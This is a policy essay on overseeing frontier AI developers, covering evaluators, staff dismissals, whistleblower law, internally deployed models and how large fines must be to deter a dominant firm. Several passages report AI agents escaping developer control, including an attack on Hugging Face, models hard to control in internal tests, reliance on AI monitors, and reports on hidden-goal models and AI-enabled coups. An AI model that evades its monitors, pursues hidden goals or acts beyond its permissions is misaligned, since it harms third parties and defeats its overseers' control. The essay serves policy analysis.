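Evaluators and officials may also hope to work for the companies they judge. Evidence from older agencies on how much this matters is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, tended to bring tougher cases if they later left to defend clients against the SEC. Perhaps they did so to show their skill to future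 employers.

AI testers who hope to work for a developer could have reason to be either tough or lenient. A developer looking for someone to attack its safeguards might well hire the outsider who broke them. It would have less reason to hire someone who told a regulator that its model should stay off the market. Today a tester who does that can still apply to the company's rivals, but a dominant developer might control most of the best jobs in the field.

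Besides expertise, independent critics need access to the companies' models and a great deal of computing power. UK AISI's testers sent one chatbot thousands of automated requests until it explained how to make anthrax. A university researcher who tried that from an ordinary account might lose the account. Academics can freely study open-weight models, including their internal signals, and these are a good substitute for now because the best ones are only months behind the leading models. If one developer pulled two years ahead, the models academics could study might lack the abilities people were worried about.

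### Experts who leave the companies

Company experts and outside experts are less separate than you would think from the headcounts, because people move from one group to the other. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who was CAISI's head of AI safety until recently, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. People with this experience know which records a company is likely to keep and which of its assurances to doubt.

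A small team of outside experts can find faults in a much larger developer's products. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, and took about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

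However, finding faults in safeguards is the easier part of the job. UK AISI's researchers do not get information about how companies train their leading models, and the institute cannot order a company to do anything. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, probably within a year or two when methods change this quickly, so an agency needs to keep recruiting people from the companies. Hiring from a dominant company might be harder if its employees had more valuable shares to give up.

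Recruits from industry also bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, at considerable cost to himself. Burns's removal shows that officials who distrust a company may also distrust the people it trained, even though few others would be qualified to run the agency.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

If there are too few outside experts, perhaps a company's own staff could check it. Employees see the training records, the failed tests and the arguments over whether to release a model, and some are willing to speak. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention in the following days. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt within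 their companies.

OpenAI had just dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

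*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports differing accounts from the three who were fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni said the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

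In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR. The public therefore does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether OpenAI treats similar conduct by other employees the same way.

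OpenAI may be right. A company with dangerous technology must be able to dismiss people who are careless with secrets, and describing the breach in public might reveal more of them. But a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could give the same explanation, and outsiders can't make OpenAI show its evidence without a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Whatever the reason, the remaining staff saw the company dismiss METR's main technical contact, and some will probably be more cautious with the next evaluator.

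### Silence and staff power

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher it dismissed in 2024, said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI treated this as a leak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself.

OpenAI's exit agreements restrained criticism more systematically. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo declined to sign, although he expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never taken back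 anyone's earned shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the provision.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because employees only had to believe that the company might. It also helped keep the practice secret. The practice ended because one person was willing to make an unusual sacrifice. The following month, former OpenAI employees were prominent among thirteen people who signed an open letter about retaliation at AI companies. The Verge Today's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their argument that ordinary protections cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were still legal.

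Employees can also use their power against the people overseeing a company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI had put a nonprofit's board in control of the company so that directors could place the public's interest ahead of investors'. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Helen Toner.

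The employees had several possible motives. The board had given them almost no explanation, and many believed it was destroying the company. They also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A law firm later found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, so the staff may have been right. Still, the board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make its decision last against nearly everyone who worked for him.

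The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Employees of a dominant developer would have no equally advanced company to join, so they would have less leverage to either restrain or rescue their managers. Their shares would also be worth more, so they would have more to lose if anyone slowed the company down.

### What whistleblower law protects

California has the most specific protection in the United States for employees who report AI risks. SB 53 covers those whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act uses that term only for risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general,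 a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Suppose an engineer at Halvard finds records suggesting that its model can help someone attack a power grid. If her job includes managing such risks, SB 53 protects her when she reports them to the attorney general. If she only makes the model run faster, she has to rely on an older California law that protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but Halvard has broken no law. SB 53 does not protect her if she takes the records to a newspaper or a private evaluator. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak over his messages to METR, SB 53 would probably not help him unless he had also reported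 a danger it covers through one of the channels it specifies.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Since August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. Whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities. They can also go public if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent, or if the authorities fail to act in time. However, the directive only protects people who report a suspected breach of EU law, and it is unclear how much it would help someone whose employer and job are in San Francisco.

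US federal law gives AI whistleblowers only partial protection. Securities law protects people who report fraud against investors, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither was written for reports about a model that is dangerous but legal to build. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover reports of substantial dangers to public safety as well as violations of the law. According to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the FRONTIER Act as introduced gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of its own rules.

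### The FRONTIER Act's new office

The July text of the act would at least create a post in charge of frontier AI, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would write the rules for developers' safety frameworks, license and supervise the verification organisations, receive unredacted reports and advise on emergency orders. Most of the rules would be due within 180 days.

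The text authorises no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers, and allows only limited fees. An earlier draft by the same sponsors would have given CAISI $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. A separate bill to put CAISI into law has made some progress, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June, but House procedure capped its funding at $20 million, according to Transformer.

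The office would need people who could recognise a bad report, even if private verifiers did most of the testing at the developers' expense. Defenders of the act could argue that this arrangement would let the office be small, which is a fair point about routine work. The office would also need those people early. ARI pointed out that the market for verifiers would take years to develop, while the act would override state laws immediately.

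As written in July, then, the act would give its new office more responsibility than CAISI has, but not the means to carry it out. Later versions could fix this by giving the office money and hiring powers. The hiring powers may matter more, because the licensed verifiers would recruit from the same small group of experts and could pass the cost of higher salaries on to the developers.

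## Do the rules reach models a company keeps for its own use?

Even a regulator with enough experts can examine only the models it knows about, and outsiders usually learn about a model through its release. Customers complain about it, researchers look for weaknesses, journalists report its failures and competitors compare it with their own. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them.

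Many legal duties also begin at release, because product-safety law developed around goods that harm the people who buy or use them. In some dangerous industries, oversight does not depend on a product's release. Kwon and Casper give the examples of nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and new drugs, whose makers must send regulators their trial plans before testing starts.

A model can now harm people outside the company that built it before it is released. The main model in July's attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That month, Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm."

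### Why a leader might keep its best model

A model can be very valuable to its developer even if it has no customers. Halvard could use its best model to design experiments for the next one, write the company's software, and work out how to price products or answer a regulator's questions. Companies already do some of this. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Keeping a model private also stops competitors from using it in their own research or training cheaper models on its answers.

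The larger a company's lead, the less revenue it loses by withholding its best model. A company that is weeks ahead will lose customers if it keeps that model to itself. Halvard, which is two years ahead, could sell a year-old model and still have the best product on the market, so it would keep most of its revenue while reserving the newer model for its own use.

Companies have held models back for long periods. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, more than a year before making it public. Such a delay can reflect caution, and OpenAI used part of the Voice Engine delay for safety research, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is acting out of caution or self-interest.

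### What the law requires before release

The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once its developer has placed it "on the market", which roughly means supplying it in the EU for the first time. A company that only uses its own model has not obviously supplied it to anyone. But the Act also covers AI systems, which combine a model with other software, and a company can put a system "into service" for its own use. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a developer that builds its model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would bring most models used inside a company under the Act.

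That may be optimistic, because the same recital excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Halvard could argue that its research model fits the exclusion, and the Commission could reply that designing the next product is essential to selling it. Halvard might also run the model only in San Francisco and say that nothing had happened in the EU. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the key boundaries remain untested.

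California and New York deal with internal use more directly. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they require a public report on a new model only when it is deployed. But a large developer must also explain in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a word neither law defines. Halvard might give the model to ten researchers in January and have the whole company relying on it by June, without anyone having decided to deploy it.

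The most useful requirement in both laws is that large developers send officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter, whether or not they release anything. But officials do not receive the underlying test results, and neither law gives them a way to check the summary. Each company also sets its own criteria for when changes to a model require a new disclosure, and a model that changes slightly every day might never meet them.

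The voluntary federal scheme depends on release even more, because its testing period falls just before a model goes to trusted partners, a point that a model kept inside the company never reaches. Officials can have real influence over a release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own staff, officials would have had no customer access to approve.

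| Rule | What outsiders would learn about a model that stayed inside | Who would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer's general safety procedures, and any serious incidents; the detailed report on a model is due when it goes on the market | EU regulators |
| SB 53 | A quarterly risk summary, and critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California officials |
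| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A quarterly risk summary, and critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New York officials |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | Federal officials |

Developers must register in New York and renew every two years, so the state will know which companies to ask, but not which models they are running. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem in many powers to demand information about a model, because officials must first know that the model exists. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let officials demand a developer's code and training data, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

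Older, more general laws can apply to an unreleased model once it has harmed someone. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, a state with subpoena powers and a known victim still could not get a full account of what had gone wrong.

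### The employees' doubts

The idea of never releasing the strongest models became public in November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

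Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Under one version, outsiders would get products for business, science or mathematics, while the most capable models stayed inside the companies. Employees who knew the possible consequences of release said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

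The sources were anonymous, and "many" employees could still be a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies. There is less doubt that stronger models exist. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a company decides that such a model is too dangerous to sell but keeps using it, the public will know less about that model than about the ones the company sells, even though its staff fear it more. In its answer, Anthropic accepts that internal use needs safeguards too, but it doesn't say who outside the company would check them.

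### OpenAI's internal reviews

OpenAI described its own rules for unreleased models on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

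The move from research to staff use is the important step for a model that will never be sold. The model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI acknowledged greatly changes the risk. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it if it doesn't. Some of the tests replay records of staff working with the company's coding assistant. OpenAI says it monitors everything the model does once employees have it.

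These precautions can fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored access for some users. The monitors may also have weaknesses. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), evaluators such as METR have testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

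The reviewers work for OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership could reject the group's advice. The framework also required safeguards during development for models in its most dangerous category, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them.

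Outsiders can verify very little about how a company applies its rules to a model it keeps for its own use. OpenAI publishes a model's test results in a system card when it releases the model, and outside testing is also tied to release. Anyone can see that a model is late, but only insiders can confirm the reason. OpenAI said, for example, that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Nobody outside can see whether a review of an internal model took place, what evidence the reviewers had or how often managers overruled them. Incidents that harm no outsider are just as hard to check. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose one, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about disclosure.

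The company's promises have some legal weight, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A prosecutor would need internal records to prove a statement was false. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for meeting SB 53 and the European code, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could presumably drop those practices without breaking the law.

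Some outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's work. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

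### Could secret models make a company too powerful to check?

Two reports from 2025 argued that internal models could do more harm than leaving regulators poorly informed. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), argued that because AI researchers are scarce and expensive, the first company whose models can do this work would gain most by having them improve their successors. This would put the company further ahead and give it more reason to keep its best models from competitors, perhaps eventually by no longer selling them.

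Stix and colleagues feared that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might go unnoticed while it helped to build later models. They also feared that a company might gain enough power to disrupt democratic government before anyone outside realised. They recommended, among other things, that companies tell selected government agencies what an internal model can do and how they have tested it.

The other report, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considered who would control such models. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. A few leaders with sole access to very capable AI might need much less help, because they could use the AI for hacking, planning or designing weapons. The report proposed sharing the most powerful capabilities among several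 groups, among other remedies. By the same argument, the 2023 threat by 700 OpenAI employees to leave would have carried less weight if models could have done their jobs.

The most alarming versions of these scenarios assume that secrecy holds, that gains from automated research compound and that no rival catches up. Secrecy has held only in part. More than two dozen people talked to Axios, and both companies have advertised their unreleased models by presenting proofs the models produced. A company would find it hard to hide a powerful model for long, but easier to hide the details. A regulator may learn from a leak that the model exists without learning what it can do or what the company is using it for.

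Compounding gains alone would not lengthen a lead. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and each improves faster as its models get better. The follower speeds up too, so it stays six months behind, though the gap in ability widens. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as productive as the follower if the research that a company's models can do doubles every year, and four times as productive if it doubles every three months. To turn six months into two years, the leader would need another advantage, such as more computing power or methods that the follower could not discover.

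Computing power costs money, which gives a company a reason to keep selling its models. In support of a "winner takes all" market, Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run, which lets a leader serve many users cheaply. That is a good reason to expect one seller to dominate, but it gives little reason to expect that company to stop selling. Halvard could, however, sell its older model while keeping its newer one for itself.

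So far, no company has pulled far ahead of the others. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and by January 2026 he had reported roughly that figure for Anthropic's own code. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still tied on Epoch AI's index in October, and Mills reported that both have much stronger models they haven't released. Both companies have also kept releasing new models. This is decent evidence against one company quickly gaining a large lead, though public tests cannot compare unreleased models.

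Oversight could fail even if Halvard had neither runaway research nor a permanent lead. Halvard could use a dangerous model for a year while officials read its quarterly summaries, as long as it kept the details to itself, which the law largely allows. Close rivals could not test a model they had no access to, but they could make it expensive for Halvard to keep the model off the market. A dominant developer would not face that pressure.

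## How large must a fine be to deter a dominant firm?

When customers cannot leave, a government has to rely more on penalties, usually fines, to make a company obey the law. Deterrence means preventing a violation by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. Economists usually analyse it with a model by Gary Becker of the University of Chicago. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. This assumption fits a company deciding whether to skip a month of safety tests fairly well, though it is debatable for crimes such as murder.

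### The formula and an example

Let *G* be a company's gain from breaking the law, compared with obeying it. Let *p* be the probability that the authorities punish the violation, and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about its average result, and not about how widely the result might vary, counts the fine as a cost of *p* × *F*. The fine deters it when

*p* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G* / *p*.

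If the authorities punish one violation in four, the fine has to be more than four times the gain. A fine that equals the gain leaves the company no worse off even if punishment is certain.

The probability *p* can be low even when each stage of enforcement works fairly well. Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance of discovering a violation, a 60% chance of proving one it has discovered, and a 70% chance of defending its decision in court. Then *p* is the product of the three, or about 25%.

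Delay also makes a fine cheaper. If the company pays after *t* years and could earn a return of *r* a year on the money until then, the expected cost today is *p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

Suppose Halvard, the invented company with a two-year lead, has revenue of $40 billion a year and would gain $2 billion from a violation, with a 25% chance of being punished for it. A fine of $8 billion ($2 billion divided by 0.25) would just cancel the expected gain.

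Suppose the law caps the fine at 3% of annual revenue, which is $1.2 billion. The expected fine is a quarter of that, or $0.3 billion. If Halvard would pay five years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the expected fine is worth about $0.19 billion today. Halvard would therefore gain roughly $1.8 billion by breaking the law. With the same delay, a fine would have to be about $12.9 billion to deter it.

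In this example, better enforcement would not deter Halvard unless the government also raised the cap. Even if punishment were certain and immediate, Halvard would pay $1.2 billion for a gain of $2 billion.

If the cap on fines is high enough, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of punishment. Investigators and courts are expensive, whereas a fine mostly transfers money. Becker showed that, if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them heavily. That policy should appeal to an understaffed agency such as the US government's AI testing centre.

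But the policy has limits. Becker suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh, so raising *F* can lower *p*. A fine also cannot exceed what the offender can pay. *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) credits Becker with the result that, under the same assumption about risk, the best fine equals the offender's entire wealth. Few governments would want to take all the wealth of a company that hospitals and tax offices depend on.

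### What dominance changes

A dominant company can gain more from a violation because it has more customers. Skipping a safety measure that costs $2 per customer saves $2 million for a company with a million customers and $2 billion for one with a billion. The larger company is no less honest, but deterring it takes a fine a thousand times larger.

Dominance also removes the penalty of losing customers to rivals. If a violation becomes public, a company with close rivals may lose business worth *L* in profit, and the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × (*F* + *L*) > *G*. With the $1.2 billion cap, Halvard would be deterred if exposure cost it more than $6.8 billion in lost profit. Such a loss would be severe, but it is imaginable in a market where customers could move to an equally good model within a week. If customers have no substitute, *L* is close to zero and the government has to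 provide the whole deterrent.

Finally, a rich company can afford to appeal. If spending $100 million on lawyers cuts the chance of a $1.2 billion fine by ten percentage points, it lowers the expected fine by $120 million. Even a failed appeal may be worthwhile because it postpones payment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years from the end of a violation to fine an AI developer. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. If Halvard's fine arrived after ten years, its expected cost today would be about $0.12 billion. The regulation somewhat reduces the advantage of a large legal team by limiting a company's written reply to the Commission's preliminary findings to 50 pages, excluding annexes.

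Other effects of dominance make deterrence easier. In *Antitrust Mega Fines in Digital Markets and Their Impact on Compliance*, Nizza and Poncibò (2024) adapted the model to large technology firms. In their account, market power increases the gain from a violation but also makes the company a more visible target. Regulators, journalists and disappointed customers all have reason to watch the market leader. They argue that very large fines promote compliance, and say that fines in the EU have led some firms to change their practices. Their algebra shows only that a larger fine raises the expected cost of a violation, not that the cost then exceeds the gain.

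A dominant company also has more future profit to lose. Suppose punishment would lead legislators to impose rules that cost Halvard another $10 billion over the following decade, in today's money. A 25% chance of that is an expected cost of $2.5 billion, which outweighs the $2 billion gain even without a fine. This may be the best reason to expect good behaviour from a dominant developer. But the threat of new rules deters Halvard only if it believes legislators would act, and a company they cannot replace has reason to doubt that.

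On balance, dominance probably makes fines less effective. Visibility can at most raise *p* from 25% to 100%, which would divide the necessary fine by four, but the gain from a violation has no such limit. Visibility also does little to expose violations involving models that a company keeps for its own use.

### The caps in AI laws

The EU has the largest penalties in force. *Article 101* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate, so most fines will presumably fall below the cap. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel,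 reduce or increase the fine.

California's SB 53 caps fines on large developers at a flat $1 million per violation (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The amount depends on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The provision covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines ten times as large.

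The FRONTIER Act, which is still in committee, would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules on transparency or verification, and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so its daily penalties would largely replace the fines in those state laws.

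The table compares these caps with revenue in 2025, the last full financial year. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, according to press reports. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $403 billion, mostly from advertising. The EU figure for Alphabet assumes that the Commission would count the whole group's revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Share of Alphabet's 2025 revenue |
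|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($390 million) | 3% ($12.1 billion) |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% | 0.0002% |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.02% for a later violation | 0.0007% for a later violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), ordinary violation | $1 million per violation per day | 2.8% for one violation lasting a year | 0.09% for one violation lasting a year |
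| FRONTIER Act (bill), defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 6.9% for one violation lasting 90 days | 0.2% for one violation lasting 90 days |

In 2025 OpenAI took in $1 million about every 40 minutes, and Alphabet about every 80 seconds. A prosecutor can allege several violations at once and add claims under more general laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But California would have to prove 8,000 violations of SB 53, at $1 million each, to reach the $8 billion that would deter Halvard.

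A flat cap on fines deters a company less as it grows, because the gain from a violation tends to grow with the business while the maximum fine stays the same. If a violation is worth 5% of revenue, as in Halvard's case, a company with revenue of $10 million gains $500,000 and could be fined $1 million, while Halvard gains $2 billion and could be fined the same amount. A cap based on revenue would grow in proportion to the gain.

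A cap set as a percentage of revenue rises as the firm grows, but it can still be too low to deter violations. With a 25% chance of punishment, a cap of 3% deters only violations worth less than 0.75% of revenue. Deterring a violation worth 5% of revenue would take a cap of 20%. The AI Act's highest cap is 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, but it applies to prohibited uses of AI. Even that cap would limit Halvard's fine to $2.8 billion.

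Turnover is also an imperfect measure of what a developer stands to gain. Alphabet's advertising revenue raises its cap so much that a 25% chance of the maximum EU fine equals an expected fine of about $3 billion, which would outweigh a $2 billion gain from AI. A developer that kept its best model for internal research might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to its investors but have very little revenue, so its maximum EU fine could be as low as €15 million. A law could instead base the cap on the company's market value or its spending on AI. The FRONTIER Act already uses AI spending, along with revenue, to decide which developers it covers.

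### Daily penalties, surrendered profits and personal liability

A daily penalty is most useful when everyone knows about the violation and the company refuses to stop. Punishment is then likely, and the company only has to compare the penalty with what it gains from another day of disobedience. If Halvard's $2 billion gain builds up evenly over a year, Halvard gains about $5.5 million a day. A penalty of $1 million a day would not stop it, but $10 million would, if Halvard expected to pay.

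Daily penalties are less effective at deterring violations that nobody has noticed. The FRONTIER Act, in the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a false report that stood for three years could in principle cost about $1.1 billion. At a 25% chance of punishment, Halvard's expected penalty would be roughly $0.27 billion, close to the expected fine under a 3% cap. Some of the bill's daily penalties are trivial. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Article 101 of the AI Act also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them.

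If a company must surrender the profits from breaking the rules, the penalty automatically grows with the gain. But surrender alone cannot deter a company that expects to escape punishment three times out of four. Halvard would have a 75% chance of keeping its $2 billion and would otherwise end up where it started, for an average gain of $1.5 billion. The authorities would have to add a fine of at least $6 billion, which brings the total back to $8 billion. A court might also struggle to value the gain in AI, because if Halvard broke the rules to finish a model four months sooner, most of the benefit might be a longer lead. The EU, Californian and proposed federal penalties do not require developers to give up their profits.

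Personal liability addresses another weakness of fines, which is that the company pays them but its managers make the decisions. An executive whose shares double in value this year may have left by the time a fine arrives, and the shareholders at that point will bear the cost. Becker's theory gives a further reason to punish individuals. He prefers fines to prison when offenders can pay them, because imprisonment costs the public money and benefits nobody directly. The case for prison is stronger when the necessary fine is more than the offender can pay or the law allows. This may well be true of a dominant company, whose size would not shorten a prison sentence for its chief executive.

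US antitrust law already allows individuals to be imprisoned in some cases, as Nizza and Poncibò note, while the EU relies mainly on fining companies. For AI, the FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully defy an emergency order. Prosecutors would have to prove what a particular person knew and intended, which is hard when a decision passes through several committees. Managers might also put less in writing, leaving evaluators and regulators with worse records.

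### The case against very large fines

Becker looked for the penalty that would minimise society's total loss, counting the offender's gain as a benefit and including the cost of enforcement. He was therefore willing to allow some violations. By this reasoning, the authorities should set the fine at the harm a violation does to others, divided by the chance of punishment. A company would then break a rule only when its gain was greater than the harm. An $8 billion fine would be absurd if Halvard filed a report two days late because its engineers were repairing a fault in hospital software.

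This is a good argument against enormous fines for minor breaches, but it offers little reassurance about catastrophic ones. If a violation could kill thousands of people, a fine based on the harm might exceed everything the company owns, and the government would collect it only after the deaths. Governments have to prevent these violations by other means, such as inspections and the power to halt a model.

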